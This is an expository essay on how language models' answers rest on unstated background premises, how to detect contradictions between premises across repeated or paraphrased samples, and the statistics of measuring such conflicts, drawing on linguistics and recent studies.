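# Do language models presuppose contradictory background premises across different samples?

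## Samples, prompts and background premises

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its answers, like a person's, rest on background premises that they do not argue for. Advice on storing passwords depends on assumptions about which attackers matter, and advice on a will may depend on the assumption that parents can leave their money to whomever they like. With a language model, though, one can ask the same question a thousand times, each time as if it were the first, and compare the premises behind the answers. Sometimes these premises differ, and sometimes they cannot all be true.

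The *prompt* is all the text a model receives before it answers, including any instructions from the company running the service and any earlier conversation. A *sample* is one answer from the model, and the same prompt can produce many different samples. A *paraphrase* rewords a prompt and keeps its meaning. A *background premise* is, roughly, a proposition that an answer relies on without arguing for it, even though the prompt left the matter open. A more exact definition will be easier to follow after an explanation of how a model produces an answer.

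### How a model draws an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is a number called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand draws, and each depends on all the tokens before it.

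Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the same scores give 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at 2 they give 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Under a second setting, top-p, the software keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales. With *p* at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens are kept, with probabilities of two thirds and one third, and the third is never sampled. If each token opened an answer resting on a different premise, the third premise would be missing from the output, even though the model's scores had not changed.

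At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so every rerun should be identical, but often they differ. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. He gave an open model from the Qwen family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All thousand runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it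 as "New York City". When he used software that fixed the order of addition regardless of batch size, all thousand texts were the same.

The Feynman texts first differ where one version says "Queens" and the other says "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. Different wording is weak evidence of different premises, so counting distinct outputs greatly overstates inconsistency.

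Experimenters cannot always control temperature and top-p. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told users of its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set one or the other but not both. The later Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both settings, according to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. Researchers who study such a model cannot use these settings to adjust its randomness, so they have to draw enough samples to see how much its outputs vary.

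Separate chats with the same model use the same weights (the numbers set during training) but share no memory. Anthropic's documentation, for example, describes its standard interface as stateless, so to continue a conversation, the programmer has to send all of it again with every request. The earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude, since a programmer may write them by hand. A trial feature lets the server keep a conversation for a short time, which saves resending it but does not carry anything into a different conversation. Where a chat product offers a "memory" across conversations, it typically works by adding stored notes to the prompt. Without such notes, a model that assumed on Monday that a user's company is in France may assume on Tuesday that it is in Belgium, because it has no record of the first assumption. Any agreement between chats has to come from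 the weights or from text that both prompts contain.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. The software samples this reasoning token by token, like the rest of the output, so every later token depends partly on any premise introduced early. Companies often hide or shorten the reasoning, so two readers may see conflicting answers without seeing where the reasoning diverged.

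### What a sentence takes for granted

A *linguistic presupposition* is a claim that a sentence takes for granted through its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which presupposes that somebody stole the tarts. The presupposition remains when the sentence is negated ("It isn't the knave that stole the tarts"), turned into a question ("Is it the knave that stole the tarts?") or qualified with "maybe". Linguists call this projection, and checking whether a claim survives negation is called the negation test. The words and constructions that carry presuppositions are called triggers. They are common and include *know*, *before*, *the* and *stop* ("China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them).

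Presupposition is easy to confuse with entailment and implicature. A sentence *entails* whatever must be true if the sentence is true, and it *implicates* what a listener would reasonably infer from the way the speaker put it. The differences become clear when a speaker negates the sentence or tries to take back the implied claim.

| Relation | Sentence | What follows from it | Survives negation? | Can the speaker take it back? |
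|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | It's the knave that stole the tarts | The knave did something illegal | No | No |
| Presupposition | It's the knave that stole the tarts | Somebody stole the tarts | Yes | Only when the sentence is embedded, for instance under "not" |
| Implicature | The knave stole most of the tarts | The knave did not steal all of them | No | Yes: "in fact, he stole them all" |

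The negation test is awkward with the word *too*, because "Fred didn't kiss Betty, too" has no clear reading. It can also mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recommends trying several kinds of embedding.

How firmly people draw these inferences depends on the trigger. In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) collected 1,279 passages of real English containing ten types of trigger, wrote a version of each with the polarity flipped, and asked five people per item how likely the supposed presupposition was to be true. The majority verdict was the same for both versions in 96 per cent of cases for temporal clauses (*before*, *after*), 95 per cent for words like *both*, and 73 per cent for change-of-state verbs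 such as *finish*, as in "Chet finished law school". For verbs that introduce a clause, the figure was only 31 per cent, partly because the group included *say* and *think*, which aren't expected to presuppose much. Even trained readers using a good test should therefore expect to disagree about what some sentences presuppose.

Presuppositions normally belong to the *common ground*, the information that the parties to a conversation presume they share. People can hold the same belief without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town, so each man knows it without knowing that the other does. If she had written to them together, it would have been common ground between them. Stalnaker (2002) defines common ground in terms of *acceptance* rather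 than belief. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation, as one does with a working hypothesis. This lets us say that a language model's answer proceeds as if something were true without deciding whether the model believes it.

When a speaker presupposes something that is not yet common ground, listeners usually accept it without comment, which is called *accommodation*. For example, somebody who hears that Betty is trying to give up drinking concludes that she used to drink. Accommodation works best with claims that are neither contentious nor surprising. A model's answer can have the same effect by accident. "When the server restarts, the stored sessions disappear" implies that the sessions are in temporary memory, and a reader who had never considered the matter may accept this without question.

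An argument can also depend on an unstated premise that no trigger word marks. Such an argument is called an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, use the example of someone who says that the weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. If *r* is the forecast and *u* is the advice, *u* does not follow from *r* alone, but it does follow if we add the premise *r → u* ("if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella"). This is only the weakest premise that makes the argument valid. The speaker may have been relying on something richer, such as that you will be outdoors or that you mind getting wet. Feng and Hunter had a language model propose the missing steps and then checked by machine whether the conclusion followed. This check can show whether a proposed premise would make the argument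 valid, but not whether the original speaker had that premise in mind.

### A working definition

Linguistic presupposition is too narrow a concept to cover background premises. A program that stores passwords in a weak form contains no words that trigger a presupposition, yet it rests on choices that nobody asked for. The concept of an argument's missing premise fits better, but much of what a model produces (code, plans, recipes, letters) is not an argument.

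The most workable starting point is a definition from software engineering. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption of a prompt and the code a model writes for it as a proposition that meets three conditions: the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it held, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but give meaningfully different code. "Meaningfully different" means that the two programs behave differently on at least one input that the prompt does not rule out.

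All three conditions carry over to prose with small changes. Take a prompt *P* and a sample *S*. A proposition *a* is a background premise of *S* when:

1. *P* does not settle *a*, either by stating it or by implying it;
2. *S* relies on *a* without arguing for it, so that some part of *S* would have to change, or would lose its support, if *a* were false;
3. there is an alternative to *a*, incompatible with it, on which somebody could write an answer that fits *P* just as well and differs in substance.

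The first condition excludes premises that the user supplied. Questions can contain false presuppositions, which models sometimes accept. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses a separate check to try to catch these. A premise can meet the second condition even if the answer states it. For example, an answer that opens with "assuming you are in France" states its premise but doesn't argue for it.

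Without the third condition, the list of premises would never end, since any answer in English also relies on the meanings of English words and on the laws of arithmetic. This condition also needs the most care outside programming, because two ways of storing a password can both be legitimate, but two dates for the same battle cannot both be correct. An alternative therefore has to fit the *prompt*, but it does not have to be true. A model that takes a date for the battle as given has a background premise whether or not the date is correct.

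Researchers already apply something like the third condition to factual questions. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) includes instructions for a model to list the possible assumptions behind an ambiguous question, such as which year, country or edition of an event it concerns. The assumptions must be mutually exclusive, and each must lead a knowledgeable person to a different answer. If one reading clearly dominates, the model is to return only that reading. This restriction is sensible because nearly every question has a far-fetched second reading, and an analyst who counted them all would find unstable premises in nearly every question.

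### Five choices in a login system

Wu's main example is the prompt "Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token." A session token is a string that the server gives a user who has logged in, so that the user doesn't have to send the password again with every click. The prompt is an *underspecified request*, meaning that several different answers would satisfy it equally well. A typical model writes a program of fewer than a dozen lines, and in doing so makes at least five choices that the prompt left open.

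| Matter | What the code does | An alternative that also fits the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Password storage | Scrambles passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break | Use bcrypt, a method designed for passwords |
| Session token | Issues a plain random identifier with no signature and no expiry | Issue a signed token that expires |
| Failed logins | Raises a bare error after three failed attempts | Return a structured error that other programs can read |
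| Keeping sessions | Holds them in the program's working memory | Write them to a database |
| Finding a user | Searches the records one after another | Keep an index |

In the first row, the prompt doesn't specify how to store passwords. The code behaves as if MD5 were good enough, and swapping in bcrypt would change what the program stores for every password while still meeting the request. By the definition, then, the use of MD5 is a background premise of the program. A user who tried the program wouldn't notice this, because logging in works equally well with MD5 or bcrypt. Wu calls such code working-but-wrong. Users wouldn't notice the premise in the fourth row either, until someone restarted the server and every user had to log in again.

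Short, purely technical tasks also involve unstated choices. When asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) wrote seven lines of code with four such choices: return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, assume exactly one pair exists, return an empty list if there is none, and use more memory to save time. Another programmer's code would mishandle the empty list if it expected the special value *None*.

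The choices also depend on each other. Wu built a tool that rewrites only the part of a program that a given assumption governs. When it replaced MD5 with bcrypt, the lines that handled a wrong password no longer fitted, because they belonged to the old method. Such knock-on effects were the main reason 17 per cent of the tool's rewritten programs were not valid code. If two samples differ in one basic premise, they will often differ in several others that follow from it, so five conflicts between them may have a single cause.

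### How well premises can be found

Researchers who study premises across thousands of samples need to identify them automatically. Wu tested how well language models do this on 180 programming tasks with 676 annotated assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. Two standard benchmarks supplied 150 of the tasks, and the other 30 were new. Assumptions about what input the program would receive appeared in 86 per cent of tasks, and assumptions about how to signal errors in 81 per cent. Assumptions about security appeared in only 3 per cent of tasks and assumptions about data storage in 4 per cent, all of them new tasks.

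The score is F₁, which combines precision (the share of proposed assumptions that are right) with recall (the share of the reference list that the method finds):

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wu computed it in two ways. On the lenient count, a proposal is correct if it falls into the same category, out of six, as an unmatched entry on the task's reference list. For the login system, "the code never locks an account" would match "the code raises a bare error after three attempts", since both concern failures. On the strict count, the two descriptions must also refer to the same decision, which Wu judged by a numerical measure of sentence similarity.

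| Method | F₁, same category | F₁, same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code patterns, no language model | 0.081 | 0.019 |
| Comments in the code, no language model | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen-32B combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |

GPT-4o's lead means little, because GPT-4o also wrote the reference list. Two developers checked the 111 entries for the 30 new tasks and kept 109, but nobody checked the other 567. The strict measure agreed with human judgement on only 24 of 30 test pairs. The best score so far from a model that didn't help write the list is 0.66. All the models in the table date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

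Extractors missed choices that no particular word signals, such as the line `users = {}`, which means the program will keep its users in temporary memory. They also made up premises. In one case the extractor reported that login tokens expire after an hour, but the code contained no such limit.

Both kinds of error compound in a count of contradictions. The combined system proposed 689 assumptions against a list of 676, so a strict score of 0.662 means about 452 matches, or two thirds of each list. To detect a conflict between two samples, an extractor has to recover the right premise from both. If its misses are independent, it will do so about 45 per cent of the time (0.67 × 0.67). If it tends to overlook the same premise in every sample, the rate rises towards 67 per cent. Either way, a raw count misses a large share of the real conflicts. It also includes false ones. If the extractor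 invents a one-hour expiry in one sample and correctly reports no expiry in the next, the count will show a conflict between two identical programs.

Experimenters can make this task easier by naming the premise in advance. "Which method does this program use to store passwords?" is far easier for a machine or a person to answer than "What does this program assume?" But experimenters who do this will find only the conflicts they thought to look for. A figure for how often a model contradicts itself therefore means little without knowing which kind of question the researchers asked and how they decided that two premises conflict.

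### Kinds of premise and kinds of change

Background premises differ in what could show them to be wrong. Some are *facts*, which evidence can settle and often has. Some are *norms*, claims about what people ought to do or what matters more. Others are *unproven claims*, which nobody has established, such as a conjecture in mathematics or the claim that insects feel pain. One choice can rest on more than one kind of premise. For example, a program that stores passwords with MD5 relies on a factual claim about how hard MD5 is to break and a norm about how much protection users are owed.

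An experimenter can look for changes in a premise by rerunning the same prompt, paraphrasing it, or changing the context (the text around the request). Applying these three methods to the three kinds of premise gives nine kinds of comparison.

| | Rerun | Paraphrase | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Two samples on the causes of a flood assume different death tolls | "How many people died?" and "What was the death toll?" | The same question at the end of a long chat about disaster relief |
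| Norms | One sample on drafting a will assumes that parents owe their children an inheritance; another assumes they do not | "Leave my son nothing" and "cut my son out of my will" | The same request after the user has mentioned a religion |
| Unproven claims | One sample on pest control counts the pain of insects; another ignores it | "Get rid of ants" and "remove an ant infestation" | The same request after a chat about animal welfare |

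An experiment should first rerun the same prompt to measure how much a premise varies when nothing in the prompt has changed. Suppose a model's advice takes insect pain into account in 70 per cent of samples, whichever of two wordings it receives. Two samples, one for each wording, will then disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the wording has no effect. Testing whether a paraphrase changes the premise therefore requires many samples of each wording.

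When the context changes between samples, the added text may be a good reason for a different premise. If a user mentions that the login page is for a class on broken security methods, MD5 becomes a sensible choice. *Premise drift* is a change in a model's background premises when nothing relevant has changed, so anyone who reports drift across contexts has to show that the added text gave no reason for the change. People will disagree about whether the user's religion is a reason to draft the will from different premises.

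## When two premises contradict each other

A *contradiction* holds between two or more premises that cannot all be true, provided that they use their terms in the same sense and concern the same situation. Two samples can rest on different premises without contradicting each other. If one login program stores passwords with bcrypt and another uses Argon2, which is also designed for passwords, the first relies on bcrypt being strong enough and the second relies on Argon2 being so. Both premises are true. But if one sample treats MD5 as safe for a bank's customers and another treats it as unsafe for them, at least one sample rests on a false premise.

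### What counts as a conflict

*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) sets out a strict and a loose reading of "cannot all be true". On the strict reading, two sentences contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. The loose reading requires only that they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are strictly compatible, since each could have sold the other a boat, but most people would take them for conflicting reports of one sale. The loose reading is closer to ordinary judgement and suits background premises better, but it depends on what the judge finds likely, so two careful judges can disagree.

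On either reading, two statements contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. A text that gives the diameter of Pluto's moon as 25 miles does not conflict with one that gives Titan's as 5,100 kilometres, and de Marneffe and colleagues built a filter to discard such pairs. A text that places Kennedy's assassination in Texas does conflict with one that places it in Washington, because he was assassinated only once. The statements must also be about the same time, since a death toll of 40 on Monday is compatible with one of 60 on Wednesday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), Aristotle included these conditions in the law of non-contradiction, under which the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of the same subject at the same time and in the same respect.

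Aristotle also distinguished contradictories from contraries. Exactly one of two contradictories is true, as with "she is sitting" and "she is not sitting". Contraries such as "the dog is black" and "the dog is white" cannot both be true, but both are false if the dog is brown. Conflicting premises are often contraries, like two dates for one battle, so a conflict shows that at least one sample is wrong without showing that the other is right. Mündler, He and colleagues measured how often both are wrong in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (2023). They had a model write an encyclopedia-style description, then gave it the text up to a certain sentence and asked it to fill a gap such as "He; was born; _", which fixed the subject but left the answer open. Both sentences were false in 63.1 per cent of the contradictions they found in ChatGPT's output. The model is long out of date,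 but the result is a good reason not to treat the majority premise as the true one.

If one sample about a flood relies on a death toll and another never touches on deaths, the two neither agree nor disagree about the toll. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) applies this rule to sets of documents, instructing the judge to leave the conflict score blank unless at least two documents make comparable statements about the same fact. Without such a rule, a model that rarely relies on specific premises would look very consistent.

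A stated condition can also remove a conflict. *TVIR* (2026), which concerns machine-written research reports, counts clashing statements as a contradiction only if the report contains no explanation, condition or update that resolves the clash. Suppose one sample reads "Assuming you live in France, children must inherit a share" and another reads "Assuming you live in England, parents may largely leave their money as they wish." Both can be correct. Without those opening words, the same advice would rest on incompatible premises about where the user lives.

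### Ambiguous words, shifting standards and two readings

One sample may presuppose that a company made a profit last year, and another that it made none. If "profit" means gross profit in the first sample and profit after interest and tax in the second, both may be right. Replacing the ambiguous word in each sample with its definition shows whether the premises still conflict.

The standard for words like *cheap*, *safe* and *tall* depends on context. "A rent of 900 euros is cheap" may be true by the standards of central Paris, and "a rent of 900 euros is expensive" may be true by the standards of a student's budget. Stating the standards removes this contradiction as well. But if both samples answered the same prompt, and it did not mention a budget, something led them to use different standards. Perhaps one assumed the user had a salary and the other assumed the user was a student living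 on a grant. Those premises might well conflict, even though the sentences about rent do not.

Two samples may also reflect different readings of the same request. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe a standard programming task that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Given the list 3, 7.5, "a", a program that looks for the largest number returns 7.5, and one that looks for the largest whole number returns 3. Neither program contains a mistake about lists, but their premises about the user conflict, because the user presumably wanted one or the other. The task's tests show that its author wanted the whole number. An analyst should therefore record conflicts about what the user meant separately from conflicts about the world, because asking the user can settle the first kind, but only evidence can settle the second.

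### Premises that fit together in pairs

Suppose three premises about a train: it leaves at nine in the morning, the trip takes under two hours, and it arrives after noon. Any two of them can be true. A train that leaves at nine can arrive after noon if the trip takes four hours, for example. All three cannot be true, because a train that leaves at nine and takes under two hours arrives before eleven. (This assumes that the line does not cross into another time zone, which is one more premise.)

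He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, proved that for any *N* of 3 or more, there is a set of *N*(*N* − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is compatible but the whole set is inconsistent. Their construction resembles the problem of colouring a map. For example, four guests are staying in three rooms, and there are six claims, one for each pair of guests, that the two sleep in different rooms. Any five of the claims can be true together, but all six cannot. An inconsistent group like this, in which removing any one claim restores consistency, is called a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*. Finding one locates the contradiction but doesn't identify which claim is false.

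Sometimes two samples' premises contradict each other only when combined with a premise from the user's prompt. For example, the prompt might give a departure time of 9 a.m., while one sample assumes the trip takes under two hours and another assumes an arrival after noon. Those two assumptions are compatible on their own, but they can't both be true given the prompt. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) uses the term "conditional contradiction" for the same pattern among documents, where a third document makes the first two conflict. A comparison of two samples therefore has to include the prompt.

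Asking a language model to rate pairs of claims does not solve the problem. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) describes a test on three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT sometimes gave the first and third claims a low score as a pair. In one case, the GPT-4 version scored them 5 because they formed a possible but uncertain chain of logic. These two claims are compatible and conflict only when the second is added, so the low score was wrong for the pair, although it was a useful warning that the full set was inconsistent.

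Checking every larger group quickly takes many more checks, since 20 premises form 190 pairs but 1,140 triples. He and his colleagues instead use a search that repeatedly splits the set in two. If the judge never errs, the search finds one conflict involving *k* of the *n* claims, and the number of checks grows only as *k* log *n*.

Nor does taking a majority vote among samples guarantee a consistent result. In the following example, each sample describes a possible timetable.

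| | Leaves at nine? | Takes under two hours? | Arrives after noon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 (9:00 to 10:30) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample 2 (9:00 to 13:00) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sample 3 (11:00 to 12:30) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority accepts all three premises, so the vote turns three possible timetables into an impossible one. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) makes the same point about voting on each question separately. The researchers built 390 case files, such as scheduling problems and rules about who may enter a building, and asked models several related questions about each. A model could answer that a statement followed from the file, contradicted it, or was left open by it. A logic solver then checked whether the answers to each bundle of questions could all be true together.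 The answers were consistent in 56 per cent of bundles at first, and in 94 per cent after the model used the solver's findings to repair them.

### The calibrated sampler

Contradictory samples can come from a system with coherent beliefs. Suppose a system is 60 per cent confident of A and 40 per cent confident of not-A, and answers by drawing at random in those proportions. Two runs will conflict 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the system's probabilities are the same on both runs and add up to 1, as they should.

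The objection applies even without random draws. A system that assigns equal probability to the three timetables above gives each of the three premises a probability of two thirds. If it is asked about each premise separately and always gives the likelier answer, it will assert all three. But the objection does not apply to the models that Salla and colleagues tested. The case files contained everything needed to answer, the models could reply "left open", and they ran at temperature 0, so neither missing facts nor random draws explain the inconsistent bundles.

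Some real language models are close to calibrated samplers. A system is *calibrated* if 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models from four families on trivia and mathematics. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. *Base models*, which have learned only to continue text, were mostly well calibrated when they answered directly. This is plausibly because a model with 70 per cent confidence and 60 per cent accuracy could improve its predictions by lowering the probability of its most likely answer, and training tends to make such simple improvements.

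The picture fits less well for models that have had further training, which are the ones people mostly use. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of these models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident, so their samples agreed more often than their accuracy justified. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, across six pairs of models, training to follow instructions raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on average, but also raised a standard measure of calibration error by 13.1 per cent. A chain of thought can have the opposite effect. When base models reasoned before answering school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but only by a weak plurality, so their samples conflicted more than calibrated uncertainty would explain.

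Good calibration over a set of questions would also not show whether any one answer is right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a system with 60 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 60 per cent of its answers are right, even though its confidence does not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

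Even where the objection succeeds in defending the system's internal state, the user still has a problem. The user usually sees one sample, and can't tell from a flat assertion of A that four reruns in ten would assert not-A. Yona and colleagues want a model's "I am confident" to mean that it would probably give the same answer again. The idea goes back to *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which breaks an answer into assertions and compares how firmly the model words each one with how confident it is. In its example, an answer states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician but attaches "I think" and "I'm not sure" to his year of birth. Ideally the hedge would also show the source of the doubt, since "it depends on what you meant" and "I don't remember" call for different responses from the user.

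Language models rarely hedge their background premises. For example, a program that stores passwords with MD5 presupposes that MD5 is suitable for passwords, but the code expresses no uncertainty about this unless the model adds a comment. A reader who does not notice the premise cannot ask how sure the model was of it.

The objection also fails to explain changes caused by wording. If a system has one degree of confidence in A, two phrasings with the same meaning should produce A equally often. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this requirement an invariance, meaning that a change to the input that is irrelevant to the task should not change the output. They stress that nobody can detect a violation by looking at one answer at a time. If A appears in 90 per cent of samples under one phrasing and 20 per cent under another, no single degree of confidence fits both figures.

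### Separating random spread from the effect of wording

Suppose a model's samples rest on one of several mutually exclusive premises, with shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Two independent samples both rest on premise *i* with probability *p*ᵢ². Adding these up gives the chance that they agree, so the chance that they conflict is

*C* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

With shares of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the squares sum to 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445, so the conflict rate is 1 − 0.445 = 0.555. The maximum rate rises with the number of premises, from 0.5 for two to 0.75 for four. A rate of 0.5 therefore means an even split if there are two premises, but a fairly strong favourite if there are four.

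The formula works only if the premises exclude one another. Suppose half of a model's samples place somebody's birth in Queens, 30 per cent in New York City and 20 per cent in Boston. Treating all three as mutually exclusive gives a contradiction rate of 0.62, but Queens is in New York City, so only pairs that include exactly one Boston sample conflict. The true rate is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. Nearly half of the 0.62 came from pairing Queens with New York City, answers that differ but don't contradict each other.

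With few samples, counting pairs is safer than putting the observed shares into the formula. Ten samples that split 6, 3 and 1 form 45 pairs, and 27 of them conflict, a rate of 0.60. The formula gives 0.54 because it also compares each sample with itself.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to programs in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They define *incoherence* as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. They proved that it is at most twice the error rate, since two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong. A conflict rate of 0.555 would imply an error rate of at least 0.2775. When at most one of the rival premises is true, their shares give a tighter limit. In the example, 40 per cent of samples are wrong even if the most common premise is correct. Both results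 assume that there is one correct answer, but a request with two legitimate readings may have more than one.

An experimenter can find the effect of wording by comparing how often samples conflict within each phrasing with how often they conflict between phrasings. For example, one phrasing might yield premise A 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time, with both yielding premise B otherwise.

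- Within the first phrasing, conflict is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18.
- Within the second, it is 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32.
- Between them, it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.74.

Average conflict within the phrasings is 0.25, so wording accounts for 0.49 of the 0.74. In general, if the shares are *p*ᵢ under one phrasing and *q*ᵢ under the other, this excess equals ½ Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)², which is zero when the shares are the same and grows with the gap between them.

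| Share of A under each phrasing | Average conflict within | Conflict between | Excess due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 90% and 20% | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows the calibrated sampler, which has many conflicts, none of them caused by wording. In the last row, the model never contradicts itself when a prompt is rerun but always does when the prompt is paraphrased, so an experimenter who only reran prompts would call it perfectly stable.

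The subtraction matters for training as well as measurement. Pres and colleagues propose scoring a pair of answers 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not, then averaging over samples. For two phrasings, that average is the negative of the between-phrasing conflict rate. The calibrated sampler would score −0.48, so training on this score alone would penalise both sensitivity to wording and variation that reflects the model's uncertainty.

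An excess is evidence of premise drift only if neither phrasing resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves open.

### How many samples rule out a rare premise

If every sample so far rests on the same premise, others may still be waiting to appear. Suppose the other premises together have a share of at least ε. Each sample misses them with probability at most 1 − ε, so *k* independent samples all miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, the experimenter needs

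*k* = log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up.

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the required number of samples is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59. If all 59 agree, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that all other premises together have a share of no more than 5 per cent. Valentin and colleagues proved a version of this bound for programs, and Richter and Papadakis use it to decide when a model has settled on one interpretation of a task.

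| Samples, all in agreement | Largest share the other premises could have (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Experiments commonly stop at ten samples or fewer, so they could miss a rival premise that appears in a quarter of all answers. Richter and Papadakis tested models on ambiguous versions of 378 programming tasks. With ten samples per task, the open model Qwen3-32B produced programs that all behaved alike on 73.0 per cent of tasks, but with 25 samples this fell to 23.8 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the drop was smaller, from 59.8 to 52.6 per cent. Experiments stop early mainly because of cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one sample per task cost about $1.30 in total, and 300 samples per task would have cost over $391.

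The samples also have to be independent. If a company's server keeps returning a stored answer, 59 identical replies may amount to one sample, so Richter and Papadakis spread their requests over different sessions and access keys. The bound applies only to the exact prompt and settings that produced the samples. An experimenter who wants the same assurance for ten paraphrases needs 59 agreeing samples from each, or 590 in all.

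## Contradictory facts

Facts are the easiest background premises to test, because an experimenter can often look up which of two conflicting claims is false. Early tests relied on reruns. In the 2023 gap-filling test by Mündler and colleagues, ChatGPT gave the computer scientist William T. Freeman's date of birth as 15 August 1955 in one sentence and his year of birth as 1960 in the second. The researchers found contradictions in 17.7 per cent of the sentences ChatGPT wrote, and called them self-contradictory hallucinations. (A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.)

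That figure depends on how the researchers asked for the second sentence. When asked to rephrase the first sentence, the model had too little freedom to contradict it. When asked to continue the text, it had so much freedom that the new sentence might not address the same point. Asking it to fill a single gap in the text worked best. The method also exposed errors that a search would have missed, since the researchers could not check 35.2 per cent of ChatGPT's contradictions against Wikipedia or other web pages.

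Some of the contradictions look more like garbled wording than conflicting views of the world. One sentence placed the PlayStation 4 in the "eighth generation of consoles in the PlayStation series", and another placed it in the fourth. The PlayStation 4 is the fourth PlayStation and belongs to the eighth generation of consoles from all makers, so the first sentence is false only because it applies a correct number to the wrong series.

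### Asking the question backwards

Rerunning the same prompt cannot show whether wording changes a premise. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* with pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Unless X and Y are equal, one answer must be yes and the other no, so an experimenter can spot a contradiction without knowing either size.

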